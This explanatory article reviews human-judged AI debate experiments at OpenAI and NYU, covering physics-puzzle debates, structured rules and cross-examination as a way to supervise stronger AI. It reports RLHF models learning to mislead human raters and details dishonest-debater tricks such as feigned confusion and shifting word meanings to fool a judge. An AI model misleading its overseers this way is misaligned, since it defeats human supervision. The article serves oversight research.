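# Human-judged debate experiments, 2019–2022: physics puzzles, reading comprehension and mostly negative results

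## The debate proposal and the case for testing it on people

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge who knows less about it than either system decides which answer is right. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and New York University (NYU) tested it using people as both debaters and judges. The results were mostly discouraging. OpenAI's judges could not reliably identify the debater with the correct answer, and NYU's judges, who worked under a time limit, did no better with arguments than without them.

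Debate is meant to solve a problem with training AI systems on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if raters can't, the training produces models that merely sound truthful.

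In 2018 this was mostly a prediction. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later tested it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They typically gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

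### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) builds up to its proposal by considering progressively harder tasks. A person can demonstrate some tasks for a machine to copy. A person can't perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can still judge the results. On harder tasks, answers may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. One could train a system to point out those flaws, but its criticisms might also be flawed, as might criticisms of those criticisms. A debate continues this exchange until there is enough information to settle the question.

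In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the agent that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. Developers would train a model by having it play against copies of itself, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play Go, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Since human time is expensive, a model that predicts the judge's verdict could decide most of the games. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

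The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. The person leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The dispute has narrowed from comparing all the merits and drawbacks of two places to how long a passport takes, which the person can look up.

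Nobody mentioned the beaches or the Alaskan summer because each agent is supposed to pick its strongest line of attack. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so her failure on this line is evidence that she would have failed on the others too. An agent that changes its answer midway ("no, Hawaii!") loses, because it has conceded that its first answer was beaten. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments as a tree, with each debate following a single branch.

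A debate follows a single branch of the tree of possible arguments, and its outcome is weak evidence about the whole tree if the debaters are mediocre. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's human experiments, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side played reasonably and raised all the relevant criticisms.

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a lying agent will keep losing to an opponent that exposes it, and training will push both agents towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Otherwise, the same training will produce skilled liars. The three researchers said that the claim might hold in some settings and fail in others, and that the only way to find out was to run experiments.

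### Why a weak judge might be enough

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them, offers a mathematical reason to take the idea seriously. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H of modest power. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.

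On its own, H can answer only problems in P, roughly the ones computers can solve quickly. If one agent gives H a hint x, the answer to a question q is yes when some hint exists that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). This gives the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, like a completed sudoku. If an opponent then replies with y, the first agent needs an x that survives every possible reply: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each extra turn adds another quantifier and, as far as anyone knows, brings harder problems within reach. If both sides play perfectly and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, H can judge any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

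Their example of how this works is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. The judge can't count them, but can make Alice split her claim. She says there are 41,538 below 500,000 and so 36,962 above. The first figure is right, so the second must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats. After about twenty rounds, the range contains a single number, and Alice's claim about it is false. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality. Doubling the range would add only one round. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no error to point to.

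To know which half contains the error, Bob has to know the true count for each half. He can in the theorem because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. That assumption caused OpenAI serious trouble in 2020, when its debaters met long arguments whose error neither side could find. The theorem also assumes a judge who is limited but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and describe the result as an analogy. It shows that a weak judge is not a barrier in principle, but it can't show that a human is a good enough judge.

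### What the judge has to do well

People differ from H in ways that can affect a debate's outcome. A debate follows only one branch of the argument, so it may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Psychologists have also documented belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. A judge with a strong belief bias will side with a falsehood they already believe, whatever the honest debater says.

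The judge also has to accept that a debater who makes two points should lose if the opponent refutes one of them, even if the other was more compelling. Without this rule, a debater could always fall back on whatever remains unanswered, and the dispute couldn't narrow. Irving and colleagues suspected that people would find the rule unintuitive. They also worried about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence taken together, because a single branch of argument represents them badly.

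The three researchers also consider whether the judge can understand the arguments. They imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow their disagreement to a single inference, and the judge might be able to check that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what the terms mean. But a debater might also slip in a step that only looks logical. The researchers expected this example to make readers uneasy, and that unease is justified.

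Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, compare debate to an amplifier. A judge who drops a mistaken belief once somebody exposes the mistake will reach better answers through debate than alone. But if the judge welcomes any argument for what they already think, a debater's best strategy is to exploit that. This suggests a threshold of judging ability above which debate works and below which it backfires, and nobody knew which side of it people were on. Irving and Askell offer the threshold as an intuition, and concede that it could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

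### People in place of models

The one formal experiment in the 2018 paper could not test that, because its judge was a program. The judge was an image classifier that was shown only six pixels of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset. Two agents saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When both agents had to declare their digit in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of debates. Comparing these figures somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the classifier was choosing between two digits in the debates instead of ten. When any wrong guess out of the ten counted as a win for the dishonest agent, the honest agent won 74.4% of the time, still a clear gain over random pixels.

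OpenAI also built a website where people could play a similar game, arguing over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Only the debaters see the photograph. They can make true or false claims about it, but each may reveal just one pixel to the judge. An honest debater might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar answers that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater replies that there should then be more green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. As the argument continues, the liar has to make claims about more of the picture, until a single pixel can expose the lie. The honest debater usually won in informal play. Irving and Askell put little weight on this result because a judge could give each player fifteen seconds to list details of the image, and a person would struggle to invent details that quickly, while an AI system might not.

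Researchers wanted to test arguments in ordinary language about hard questions, but in early 2019 no AI system was close to being able to argue that way. Irving and Askell proposed starting anyway, with people as the debaters as well as the judges. The biggest unknown concerned human judgment, which they could study without machine learning. Each experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge.

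They thought a failure would be useful because it would leave more time to switch to another method. They expected supervision to get harder as systems grew more capable, so a method that failed with human debaters was unlikely to do better with stronger ones. A success would be harder to interpret because most people have little practice at sustained, self-consistent lying, and many dislike it. Honest debaters might therefore win for reasons that would not apply to a trained model.

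Irving and Askell's own first attempts were small. In one, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question about complexity classes in front of a layperson. The layperson misunderstood the question, the honest debater never noticed, and the liar won. In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers could solve a logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. Every judge picked the honest debater, including several who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell offered it as an illustration and warned against treating it as data, but it was an early sign that the outcome could depend heavily on the format.

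The argument that language models are too weak to debate no longer holds. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for example, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran debates on programming and logic puzzles with language models in every role, including judge. The argument about human judgment still holds, because debates judged by a model don't test whether people can judge them.

### How the experiments work

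Experimenters in 2019 could not recruit superhuman debaters, so they used debaters who knew more than the judge, as the 2018 paper had done by hiding pixels from the judge. This difference in knowledge is the expertise gap. At OpenAI, as Barnes told Filan, people who had studied physics debated physics problems in front of judges who knew little of the subject. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, created the gap by limiting the judges' reading time. Debaters read a whole text, usually a science fiction story of about 5,000 words, while judges had 90 seconds with it. Such a gap is an imperfect substitute for superhuman ability, because someone who has read a story knows things the judge doesn't but does not reason in ways the judge could never follow.

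The experimenters also need to know the correct answer so they can score the judge. This is a little artificial, since debate is meant for questions with no answer key. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and the judge must have something solid to check, such as a quotation that the debaters can't fake. Irving and Askell add that a full proof of the right answer should not fit within the length limit; otherwise the honest debater could write it out and the opponent would be irrelevant. They also warn against "tells" such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to invent a lie.

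In the original proposal, each agent chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. The experiments instead assign the sides. An honest debater defends the correct answer, and a dishonest debater defends a wrong one and may mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues recommended assigning sides in tests with people, who might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit. If honesty beats every lie that a determined opponent can come up with, then a model trained only to win should end up honest. But an experiment tests only the lies that its own debaters think of, so it can't show that honesty beats every lie.

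Experimenters also need a baseline to compare a judge's score with. On a question with two options, a coin flip is right half the time, and a judge who can skim the text should do better than that without help. Parrish and colleagues therefore had people answer questions under the same time limit without the arguments, some with only the text and others with the text and a few quoted passages. The design resembles sandwiching, in which non-experts with some form of help try to match experts' answers. Michael and colleagues chose a different baseline, which they call consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which the judge relies on one knowledgeable source, hears no opponent contradict it, and can't tell whether it is lying.

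## OpenAI's free-form debates about physics puzzles, 2019

A group at OpenAI named Reflection-Humans ran the company's first sustained series of human debates in the second half of 2019. Its main researchers were Beth Barnes, Long Ouyang, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. Christiano and Irving were two of the three people behind the original proposal. Reflection was one of four safety teams at OpenAI. *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019) describes its job as learning what people want by asking them questions, and getting answers they would still endorse after reflection.

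*Writeup* compares the problem to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wanted rules under which the expert does best by telling the truth, even though the layperson can't check the physics. Rules that worked on human experts might also work in training.

In *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a Future of Life Institute interview recorded before this work, Irving described how a debate should go, using the question of whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP. A debater who gives a false definition of NP loses at once, because the opponent can point the judge to Wikipedia. The liar therefore has to stay close to the truth, while the honest debater keeps asking for something concrete, such as the algorithm that quantum computers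 would use. A liar who says only that one might exist will probably lose, but inventing one lets the opponent take it apart, perhaps down to a line of algebra that the judge can check. The honest debater's strategy depends on the judge noticing when a debater has failed to answer.

### The first design

In the first debates, two debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, or about sixty words, and could otherwise say whatever they liked. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines.

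The easier baseline was how often judges picked the right answer before seeing any information. The harder one was how often they picked it after reading a single explanation, which might defend the correct answer or an incorrect one. The single-explanation setup resembles the consultancy condition NYU used later, but has no conversation. The harder baseline is more informative because a layperson may learn some physics from any well-informed explanation. Debate has to beat this baseline to show that having an opponent helps.

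Barnes and colleagues abandoned the plan partly because Mechanical Turk workers try to finish tasks as fast as possible, and they worried that the data would be poor even if they screened for able people. They also suspected that judges needed to interact with the debaters instead of just reading a finished transcript. So they brought in better judges and let them do that. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

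That makes it less likely that the failures happened because the judges weren't trying. Filan asked Barnes whether the problem was just that people find such arguments hard to follow, and Barnes thought it was more fundamental. When two physicists argue about a problem the listener doesn't understand, the listener will hear each accuse the other of a mistake. The listener could follow every sentence and still not know which accusation to pursue.

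Careless judging was also a problem, and it returned when the team recruited online workers again in 2020. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano attribute the low-quality verdicts at least partly to inattention or weak critical reasoning. They screened recruits with a short test, accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition preserved the expertise gap, since the team wanted judges who could think clearly but would still find the debate questions hard.

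### Why physics

The team also tried questions about texts, with judges seeing only limited quotations, before it settled on physics. It chose physics partly because the questions depend on concepts the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing. Someone who hasn't read a story can usually understand a fact from it once it is quoted, but a judge who doesn't understand why things float is harder to help. This makes physics a better stand-in for superhuman knowledge.

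The questions came from Epstein's *Thinking Physics* (2005), a book of short puzzles on topics from mechanics to relativity. Most require a careful grasp of some concept and little calculation. Epstein also explains why the tempting wrong answers are wrong. The book is a good source for debates because a dishonest debater needs a tempting wrong answer.

One of the puzzles is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the ice melts into that same weight of water, so it exactly fills the space the ice had taken up in the water. The bubble makes the ice float higher but doesn't change its weight.

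The book's version has three icebergs in three baths, each full to the brim, according to *Icebergs in baths*, neorich's request for help on a physics forum. One iceberg contains air, one contains unfrozen water, and one contains a railway spike. When they melt, the first two baths stay full and the level in the third goes down. While the ice holds the spike up, the spike's weight displaces an equal weight of water. Once the spike sinks, it displaces only its own volume, which is much less because iron is so dense. Barnes told Filan that people get very confused about these icebergs.

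Barnes and colleagues list their criteria for questions. Smart, attentive judges should often get the question wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right. The experimenters should understand the problem well enough to see which claims in a debate are true and how the parts of an argument fit together. No single insight should settle the question, because the researchers were interested in answers that combine several strands of reasoning. The question should need little formal mathematics, because they were already fairly confident that debate would work there. It should also have one clearly right answer, which the debaters know from understanding the problem and not just from having seen what happens.

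A question about slinkies was unsuitable for debate. Videos show their counterintuitive behavior beyond doubt, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation for it, so an honest debater could say only that it happens. A debate needs an argument with parts, so that the two sides can find the part they disagree about, and an unexplained observation has no such parts. The researchers said they neither expected nor required debate to work in such cases, and they avoided questions of this kind. That was sensible for finding faults in the method, but it excluded much of what experts know, since a doctor, for example, may be confident that a treatment works without being able to say why.

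Other questions looked promising until someone tried to write the dishonest argument and found that ambiguous wording allowed a reasonable case for a different answer. A debate on such a question can become an argument about what the question means, which is not a useful test. Rewording sometimes helped. In 2020 the team added a question-definer, whom the debaters could ask what the puzzle meant. This person knew no more physics than a judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer.

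The researchers were looking for the easiest questions that debate should handle but didn't. They chose confusing questions, so the judges' failures can't show how often debate would fail on questions in general.

### How the dishonest debater escaped

In one of the iceberg debates, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, however its density varied from place to place. This looks like a good trap. If the dishonest debater says yes, then only the total weight matters, and an air bubble is just a region of very low density. Saying no would be a false claim that the honest debater could attack.

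The dishonest debater did neither, and instead asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. The dishonest debater then asked the honest debater how the answer could be the same for "A and W even though their densities are different", presumably meaning the icebergs with air and water inside. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was feigning confusion to play for time, and asked the new question to try to take control of the debate.

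A judge would understandably let this pass, because an honest person who was unsure of the question might have asked for the same clarification, so the request doesn't prove bad faith. The honest debater now has two things to answer in 350 characters. Answering both leaves little room to press the original point, but ignoring the new question makes them look evasive themselves.

This was one of several ways the dishonest debater could avoid answering. They could also ignore a question or say that it was too vague. Barnes told Filan that a debater whose hidden mistake came under attack might also accuse the other side of a mistake, or pretend that the criticism had been about something else. Judges had trouble keeping track of which objections and questions a debater had dealt with. As a result, the debates often failed to narrow, and each debater restated the most compelling part of their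 own case in slightly different words.

In the prime-counting example, Alice had to commit to a figure for each half of the range, but a free-text debate doesn't force debaters to commit to anything. The honest debater could ask for a figure, but only the judge could penalize the opponent for withholding it, and the judge often couldn't tell that anything was missing.

Barnes and colleagues describe another problem besides dodging. A dishonest debater might begin by breaking the question down in the wrong way. Every later claim could be true and the argument would still lead to the wrong answer. Refuting the claims one at a time doesn't help the honest debater, because the mistake is in how they fit together or in what they leave out.

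The forum post by neorich contains an argument of this kind, though neorich was sincerely puzzled rather than trying to mislead anyone. The argument begins by treating the iceberg as ice plus air. Air has weight, so the iceberg must push aside enough water to support both. When the iceberg melts, the ice stays in the bath as water, but the air escapes. Some of the water had been pushed aside because of the air's weight, and nothing replaces the air, so the level must fall.

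A layperson has no obvious reason to object to any of these steps, but the argument leaves out the air around the iceberg. The bubble makes the ice stand higher, so the iceberg pushes aside extra air as well as water. That extra air has the same volume as the bubble, so if the air inside the bubble is as dense as the air outside, the added lift exactly supports the weight of the air inside, and the water level doesn't fall. To explain this, an honest debater would have to persuade the judge that air holds things up a little, as water does, and then that this lift equals the weight of the air in the bubble. That is a lot to fit into sixty words, and it doesn't explain the simple argument for the right answer, which is that the ice turns into the same weight of water that it displaced.

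The team noticed that debates seemed to go worse for honesty when the honest debater could only attack. This happened when the dishonest debater made a compelling case first, and debates seemed to go better when the honest debater built a case. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised a related concern from policy debate, a competitive format in American schools and universities, where attacking and defending are known to be unequal tasks. The researchers also worried that speaking first or last might give a debater an advantage, in which case an honest debater could lose because of the speaking order.

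OpenAI's researchers tried several remedies, including formal styles of argument and making debaters commit to claims in advance. These eventually led to a structured set of rules in which each side builds a case and attacks the other's.

### The 90% target

The failures led the team to stop comparing judges' accuracy with the two baselines and set a fixed target instead. Judges had to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, taking no more than ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Barnes and colleagues also required, less formally, that the experimenters and participants come away feeling that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage.

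In theory, a much lower standard would be enough, since honesty only has to beat each dishonest strategy more than half the time. But a narrow win against human liars could disappear against better ones. A wide margin gives some protection, though the researchers were not confident that even a format that beat every human trick would hold up against superhuman debaters.

The other attraction was speed, because the researchers could try a format, see it fail, work out why and change it without first collecting hundreds of verdicts. Reliably detecting the difference between judges who are right 60% of the time and judges who are right 70% of the time takes roughly 350 independent judgments in each condition. Far fewer are needed to see that a format falls well short of 90%. If judges were right 90% of the time, they would get three or more of the first five debates wrong less than 1% of the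 time.

It takes more debates to show that a format works, since nine correct verdicts out of ten are still compatible with a true rate of under 60%. If debates began to work reliably, the team planned to run more of them, choose harder questions and invite people to break the format, possibly for a bounty. The team would count it as a positive result if a format held up against the hardest questions and most devious strategies anyone could produce. A negative result would ideally be a clear account of why debate can't work for some class of questions, but a single question with a dishonest strategy that reliably wins would also count.

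Without the baselines, however, the team could not tell whether debate helped. If judges were right 40% of the time unaided and 75% after a debate, the format would miss the target despite having helped a great deal. It would miss by the same amount if one explanation had been enough to get judges to 75% and the second debater had added nothing. The target also did not measure how much better one set of rules was than another when both fell short, so the researchers had to rely more on their own impression of what was going wrong. They were closely involved in the work, and by the last quarter of 2019 they were testing mostly among themselves instead of with outside debaters and judges.

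The write-up doesn't report how often judges were right, so its claim that free-text debates didn't work reliably rests on the team's own observation. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the team's work, and described it as "fiddling around" with people playing the part of the models.

One transcript is enough to show that a debater can avoid a dangerous question by feigning confusion, and the researchers had no obvious motive to exaggerate the failures of a method that two of them had invented. But readers can't tell from a transcript how often this trick decides the verdict, or whether judges would have done better without a debate.

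The result also came sooner than Irving had planned for. In April 2019, he had proposed paying debaters more for a successful lie than for a successful honest argument, to find out how large the reward for lying had to be before honest debaters lost. That experiment requires a format in which honest debaters win to begin with, and the team didn't yet have one.

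## The structured rules OpenAI adopted, and cross-examination

By the end of 2019, the Reflection-Humans team had replaced free-text debate with a set of rules that made questions much harder to dodge. The most important rule was recursion, which limited each round to one disputed part of the previous round, so the honest debater no longer had to keep bringing the argument back to its weak point.

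### How a round works

In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. They write their arguments at the same time, each using two to four smaller claims and at most 250 characters in total, a hundred fewer than the limit for a single statement in the free-text debates. Then, again at the same time, each debater can object to particular claims in the other's argument or to the way the claims fit together, with another 250 characters for all their objections.

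The team made the rules symmetric to remove the imbalances that had worried them in free-text debates. Each debater builds a case and attacks the other's, and neither goes first.

Each debater then must concede or challenge every objection to their argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the debater's own argument. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate, so challenging an objection means being willing to stake the debate on it. The team hadn't settled who should choose among the challenged objections, so to be conservative it let the dishonest debater do it.

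The debate ends when it reaches a round limit or when no challenged objections remain. The judge can read the earlier rounds for context but decides only the last one, by asking whether that round's claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. The judge therefore compares two short statements about something narrow, whereas a judge of a free-text debate had to weigh two whole cases.

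When a debate ended early because the debaters had conceded every objection, the team told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any of those objections after a debate about it. But a debater can have good reason to concede a bad objection. Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. An objection that is probably wrong but would succeed 20% of the time is then worth raising. If the honest debater challenges it, the whole debate depends on it, and the honest debater wins 80% of the time. If conceding would leave the honest debater with an 85% chance, conceding is the better move, and the judge then treats a bad objection as a good one. Barnes and colleagues recognized this and were fairly sure that their instruction was wrong, but they had nothing better to replace it with.

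### Counting primes

The team illustrates the rules with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The right answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The dishonest debater says there are nine, with five up to 10, which leaves four between 11 and 20. Four is correct for the upper half, so the honest debater objects that the lower half contains only four primes. That objection becomes the subject of the next round.

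Now the dishonest debater has to argue that there are five primes up to 10. They claim two primes "between 5 and 10", which leaves three up to 5. Three is correct, since 2, 3 and 5 are all prime. Two is correct only if "between 5 and 10" includes 5. In that case the primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice, so the two figures don't add up to the number of primes up to 10. If the range excludes 5, its only prime is 7, and the claim is false.

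The argument fails whether or not 5 was included, but at a different step in each case, so the dishonest debater wants to delay saying whether it was. If the honest debater attacks the figure of two, the dishonest debater can say that 5 was included, and if the honest debater attacks the addition, the dishonest debater can say that it wasn't.

So before objecting to anything, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the symbols <, > and =. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then objects that there is only one prime in that range. In the last round the judge sees this objection, the claim that there are two primes, and the dishonest debater's definition, and only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. If the dishonest debater had said that 5 was included, the honest debater would have objected to the addition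 instead.

### The iceberg problem

A phrase with two meanings is easy to sort out when the subject is counting. In the physics debates, Barnes and colleagues found that ordinary phrases had many more than two meanings, and that recursion made the ambiguity worse. A debater can rarely define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters. Recursion also separates a claim from the argument around it, so a judge who sees only that claim can't easily tell which meaning the rest of the argument needed.

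The team's main example comes from the debates about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The mistake in this argument is in what "the iceberg" refers to.

An iceberg made of 900 grams of ice pushes aside its own weight of water, about 900 milliliters, with or without an air bubble inside. With the bubble, part of the volume below the waterline is air. Once the air escapes, the ice settles lower and fills that whole volume. The displacement of "the iceberg" therefore increases if the word means only the ice, and stays the same if it means the ice with its air.

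If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater can claim to have meant the ice. If the honest debater denies that the water spills over, the dishonest debater can claim to have meant the whole object, whose displacement would have to increase for the bath to overflow. Each reply sounds reasonable in the round where it is given.

In general, the dishonest debater argues for an answer Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. But X has two meanings. In one sense it is true but doesn't imply Y, and in the other it implies Y but is false. When either step is challenged, the debater uses the meaning that supports it. Philosophers call a similar trick the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one afterwards.

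The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. Barnes and colleagues suggest a way to word this for the iceberg, but their sentence uses about 220 of the 250 available characters, and to understand it the judge has to remember how the opponent used the phrase in an earlier round. They found that such explanations didn't work reliably. The judge can't simply rule against anyone who is vague either, because with so little space the honest debater will be vague too. "The displacement due to the iceberg" can also refer to the air that the iceberg pushes aside, or depend on which of two definitions of weight the debater has in mind. Clearing up one of these ambiguities takes space that the debater needs for the others. The team expected these problems to get much worse with concepts harder than displacement.

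### Cross-examination

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, then letting them make moves only by referring to that list. Barnes told Filan this was hopeless, because nobody can write down an answer to every question a hostile opponent might ask. Barnes discussed the problem with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss suggested putting the opponent's questions to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

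In cross-examination, the system saves a copy of a debater whenever they make a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. Questions and answers can each be up to 200 characters long, and the opponent can quote an exchange to the judge in place of an argument. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up none of the judge's time unless someone quotes it. The opponent can also ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, each time to a fresh copy, and show the judge the most useful answer.

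The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. If they all give the same answer, the dishonest debater has in effect committed to one meaning, and the honest debater can attack the step that fails under it.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. If the copies usually answer that it's only the ice, the honest debater points out that more ice under water doesn't mean more total displacement. If they usually answer that it's ice and air, the honest debater points out that the air escapes instead of sinking lower with the ice.

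A copy could also refuse to choose, or say that neither description is right. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, quote the refusals as evidence of bad faith. They also argue that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later, because the opponent can point to the earlier non-answer. Still, they thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might get around the rule.

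Cross-examination depends on the honest debater predicting what the copies will say, because it chooses its line of attack based on those answers. Barnes told Filan that both debaters would be copies of the same model and share its internal activations, so each would have access to the other's planned answers. People don't have this access, and two separately trained models wouldn't necessarily have it either.

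The write-up reports that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, based on several examples. It gives no count of debates won with and without it, so the main support for the rule is the argument for why it should work.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

There was also a theoretical argument. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate with perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE. Debate in its original form can't go further because a computer with enough memory to hold one transcript could find the best play by trying every possible debate in turn. Barnes and colleagues argue that ambiguity is one way this limit shows up in practice.

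Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps, and the computer's memory at any one step is too long for the judge to read in full. The dishonest debater gives a false final state. As with the primes, the debaters can split the run in half, and the dishonest debater has to say what state the computer was in at the midpoint. If that state were short enough to write out, the honest debater could challenge whichever half contains an error. Because it is too long, the dishonest debater gives a vague description and can decide later what it meant.

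At the first split, one question is enough to deal with a vague midpoint. The midpoint state that follows from the start must differ in at least one bit from a state that would lead to the false ending. The honest debater asks for that bit and challenges the half that the answer makes false. But after another split or two, the start and end of the disputed stretch are vague as well. There may be exponentially many ways to interpret the three descriptions, and no manageable number of questions can settle which half is wrong.

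With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater saved at the start of the debate about any bit at any step of the run. If the copies answer consistently, the dishonest debater is committed to every detail of the run, as if it had written them all out beforehand. The honest debater keeps halving the run until one faulty step remains, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater then changes one of those bits, the honest debater asks the early copies about it until one contradicts the new value.

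Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponentially many steps to check. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a 2020 post comparing methods for supervising AI, places ordinary debate at PSPACE, four other proposals higher, at EXP, and debate with cross-examination higher still, at NEXP.

Like the PSPACE result, this one assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It doesn't show that a person or a trained model could find the winning questions, and NEXP contains many problems that no realistic model could solve.

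Theorists still use the term "cross-examination", but not always for the same procedure. The UK's AI Security Institute lists the 2020 version among the alternative debate protocols in its research agenda. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a simpler procedure, in which one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to a single wrong step. This is close to the complete written commitment that Barnes had given up on. It works in their setting because the judge doesn't have to read most of what the debater writes. For a computation with s elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. But the debater must be able to write down the whole computation, and the method doesn't extend debate beyond roughly the problems in PSPACE.

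### Cross-examining people

OpenAI's debaters were people, so the team couldn't save copies of them. Barnes and colleagues describe two substitutes meant to give debaters the same incentives that saved copies would.

One method is backtracking. If a debater answers a question about an earlier statement in a way that surprises the opponent, the debate returns to the round where the statement appeared. The debater confirms what they will say the statement meant, and the debate continues from there, with the opponent free to make different moves. When a debate ends without anyone needing to backtrack, both sides have correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as making them commit to those answers at the start.

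Backtracking only works if people play in good faith. A debater who was about to lose could keep sending the debate back, and it might never finish. The debaters also have to tell each other a good deal about how they plan to answer. The team thought this was acceptable because it already had an argument that the rule would give models the right incentives, and only needed a version that people could play. But it limits what the human debates could show, because the team ran the experiments to find tricks that a determined liar could use, and backtracking depends on the liar cooperating with a rule designed to catch them.

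The other substitute uses teams of two and needs less trust. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue while their partners wait outside. Both debaters can write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed the meaning of an earlier statement, she can issue a challenge. Bob's partner then comes in, reads the debate and the notes only up to the relevant point, and answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner reads the whole debate along with both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. If Bob has been consistent, the two answers should look alike and Alice's partner can only guess at random. If he has been adjusting his meaning to suit the argument, Alice's partner should be able to tell the answers apart.

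The team had not tested this version when it published the rules in early 2020, and readers quickly found problems with it. One asked what happens if the guess is wrong. Even if a wrong guess loses the debate, a random guess wins half the time. Anyone with less than an even chance of convincing the judge should therefore issue a challenge, whether or not they suspect anything, and a dishonest debater who is losing could do this to raise their chance of winning to one half.

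The same reader noticed that a challenge lets the challenger's partner read the whole debate. A debater who had contradicted themselves might therefore challenge just so their partner would know which story to stick to. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, the dishonest team could also use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

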